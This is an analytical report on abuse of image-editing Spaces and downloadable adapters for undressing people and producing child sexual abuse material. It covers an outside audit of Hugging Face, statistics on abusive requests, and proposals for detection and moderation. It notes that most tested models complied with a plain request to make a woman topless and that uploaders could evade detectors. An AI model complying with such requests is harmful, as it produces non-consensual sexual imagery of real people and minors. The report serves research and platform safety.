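In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited Hugging Face from the outside for the European non-profit AI Forensics. They examined Spaces, which are web applications on the site that let visitors run a model without installing anything.

On 25 June 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. A language model then searched the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video for safeguards. Only 3%, or about 15, checked the finished output, and none checked the prompts or uploaded pictures. This method could miss safeguards built into the underlying model or run on an outside service.

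The researchers therefore also tested the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless. Seven complied. The researchers did not try to get around any safeguards, so the other two might have complied with different wording. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, but these are among the tools visitors are most likely to try.

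The team set up its own image-editing Spaces to find out what people use such tools for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted these into categories, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
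|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable people accounted for 3.6% of requests. Most of the rest were about apparently ordinary people, although the researchers could not tell how many were real.

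Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but this is doubtful. After an error, someone who wanted a nude picture might have been more likely to reword the request and try again than someone who wanted to remove a background. People whose requests other tools had refused may also have been more likely to try an unfamiliar Space. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record accounts, so they can't say how many people made the requests. The experiment is still good evidence that many people try to use ordinary-looking editing tools for abuse.

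AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication. According to the copy of WIRED's article that credits reporter Matt Burgess, the company had not answered the magazine's questions. Two days after the audit, however, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter from US Senator Margaret Hassan to Hugging Face. The letter cites WIRED for two replies from the company, perhaps from a later version of the article. Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and was working on it. It had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

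Bouchaud disagreed, telling WIRED that the company could easily filter what goes into and comes out of a Space. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a paper from AI Forensics, proposes testing the tools from outside instead. The group's software submits a picture to a Space, then checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% are built with Gradio, a common framework for such applications, and software can operate almost any Gradio application automatically.

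In August 2026, the system found several Spaces that could undress people in photographs. This is good evidence that Hugging Face could test many Spaces automatically, but not that it could filter every request. Bouchaud and Faddoul did not publish error rates, and they acknowledge that their face-matching threshold is arbitrary. The test also misses abusive pictures in which the person stays clothed, and tools that generate a celebrity's face without an uploaded photograph. A developer could also change a Space after it passed, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test.

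The audit prompted political action within days. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August how many abusive tools it had identified and removed, and how someone depicted could report one. A regulator that can demand answers can get information like this, which outside researchers can't easily find through their own tests.

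Downloadable adapters need a different audit. An adapter has no application code to check for safeguards, and the host can't see what people ask for when they run it at home. The six-word test worked because the models could edit any picture an auditor supplied. The same approach would reveal an actress's face in an adapter called "Test model" only if the auditor happened to find a prompt that produced it. A host could fix every problem the audit found in Spaces and still distribute thousands of adapters with undisclosed content.

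### Screening before publication

A host could hold each new adapter until it passes an automatic check. The main argument for checking before publication is that nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Cui and colleagues found many such copies in a public archive.

The obvious objection is that software would block lawful work. For a test with a false positive rate of 0.5%, Civitai's average of 280 uploads a day up to the end of 2024 would produce

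280 × 0.005 = 1.4 false flags a day

A moderator who spent ten minutes on each would need about 14 minutes a day. The real workload would probably be higher, because a screen for signs of childhood would also flag ordinary adapters that depict children. It still looks manageable if a flag leads only to a delay and a human review.

Screening the existing catalogue would take more work. At the same rate, Civitai's 221,304 adapters would produce about 1,100 false flags, which would take roughly 184 hours to review. The host could start with the most downloaded files and spread the rest over several months.

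If EU authorities required screening, the requirement would have to be narrow, because they may not impose a general duty to monitor uploads. The case is strongest for CSAM, which is illegal in at least some form in every jurisdiction discussed here and which no consent could make acceptable. Screening for real people's faces would raise more difficult questions, because software can't distinguish a model made to deepfake an actress from one she commissioned.

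### Mandatory training records

Hosts could also require every uploader to provide a record of the training images, captions and settings. Most adapters lack a detailed record, so this would give moderators much more to compare with the public page.

Uploaders can invent records, and some honest hobbyists may have lost theirs. Publishing the images could also violate copyright or the privacy of the people in them. Hosts could reduce these problems by keeping records confidential and accepting a hash of the image collection instead of the images. In a dispute, the uploader could give the images to an examiner, who could check them against the hash.

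A hash can't prove that an uploader trained the adapter on those images, but an examiner could repeat the training in serious cases. A platform that trains adapters for its users, as the Chinese platform in the Ultraman case did, can create the record itself, which would be more reliable than a form filled in afterwards.

Even an unreliable record would help hold uploaders responsible. An uploader who leaves a description blank can claim they forgot, but one who declares that an adapter contains only landscapes after training it on 30 photographs of an actress has made a specific false statement. Hosts should still accept older adapters without a record and label them as undocumented, because rejecting them would remove a great deal of harmless work.

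Training records would help less with combinations of harmless files. Civitai has publicly committed to keeping CSAM out of training data and acknowledges that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. The training records for such a model could all be accurate.

### A shared detector

Small hosts may not have the staff to build detectors and keep them current. Suppose a detector costs $200,000 a year to maintain. A host with 10,000 uploads a year would pay $20 per upload. If several hosts with a million uploads a year between them shared the detector, they would pay 20 cents per upload. Cost is a weaker excuse for Hugging Face. Huang (2026) said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion.

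An authorised child-safety body could run the detector for all of them and would have the best chance of confirming a flag lawfully. Thorn has relevant expertise, but its staff helped to develop Gaussian probing, so it should not be the only organisation to measure the detector's errors.

Hosts might not have to send the adapters themselves to the child-safety body. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weight-space screen reduces an adapter to 12,480 numbers, or about 50 KB at four bytes per number, compared with about 25 MB for a rank-32 adapter. A host could calculate these numbers, send them to the body and receive a result. The body would keep its classifier secret and ask for the file only if it needed to investigate a flagged adapter. Someone would first have to test the screen on CSAM adapters.

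If auditing is centralised and every host relies on one detector, an uploader who finds a way around it can use the same method everywhere, and a false flag can remove someone's work from every site at once. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose reporting weaknesses privately, which would help with evasion. To guard against false flags, each host should make its own decision after a human review, and outside auditors should regularly measure the error rate.

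Governments or companies might also extend the system to other content. A detector built for CSAM could later screen for adult pornography or caricatures of politicians. The contracts between the hosts and the child-safety body should list the permitted categories, and adding a category should require a public decision. Misuse would still be possible, but hosts and users would know when the purpose had changed.

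### Audits triggered by complaints

The proposal that requires the fewest resources is to examine an adapter only when someone complains. This limits intrusion into other people's work and makes a positive result much more reliable. If the complaint names the person depicted, the host also knows which face to test for.

However, people can't complain about a file until they find it, which is difficult when it is named "Test model". Private individuals are even less likely to find a model of themselves, and they have no agent or fan community to look for one. A system based only on complaints would therefore protect famous people best. It could also lead to false complaints from rivals or people who dislike lawful sexual art.

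A host can deal with false complaints by asking for some evidence and letting the uploader reply. To find content that nobody reports, a regulator or independent auditor could examine a random sample of files. If 0.5% of a host's files broke its rules, the chance of finding at least one among 600 would be

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that the auditor recognises every violation, which current methods can't guarantee. The auditor could publish the result for the host as a whole without accusing every uploader in the sample. Unlike a complaint, a random check would also give the host a reason to look for files whose labels reveal nothing.

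These proposals work best together. Uploaders would declare what they trained on, hosts would screen new files and handle complaints, and authorised bodies would investigate suspected CSAM. Regulators and independent researchers would check whether hosts were fulfilling their responsibilities. Small hosts could use a shared detector and review only flagged or reported files, while large ones would also have to pay for regular outside audits.

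### Would the files just move elsewhere?

When one host tightens its rules, uploaders can move to another, as 404 Media found when users copied the banned Civitai models to Hugging Face. They can also move to torrents and private groups, where no host will screen files or answer complaints.

Regulation can leave a similar gap. Stan (2026) argued in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that an EU ban on nudification apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face that such apps draw on. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the planned ban also covers AI systems without reasonable safeguards, which might include some Spaces. It is less likely to cover a separate adapter.

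Removing a file from a popular host is useful even if copies move elsewhere, because a person who has to find a private archive, install software and match an adapter to its base model faces more obstacles than someone who clicks a button on a website. This displacement is also a reason for hosts to cooperate. They could share hashes of the files they remove, so that other hosts can block exact copies on upload. They should also share the reason for each removal, since a file that breaks one host's rules may be lawful and allowed on another.

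Nobody has measured whether the Civitai ban reduced total use of these models. Wagner and Cetinic recorded download counts on Civitai before the ban, and researchers could compare them with downloads of the same files on Hugging Face afterwards. That comparison would miss downloads from torrents and private groups, so a fall would show only that fewer people were getting the models from public hosts.
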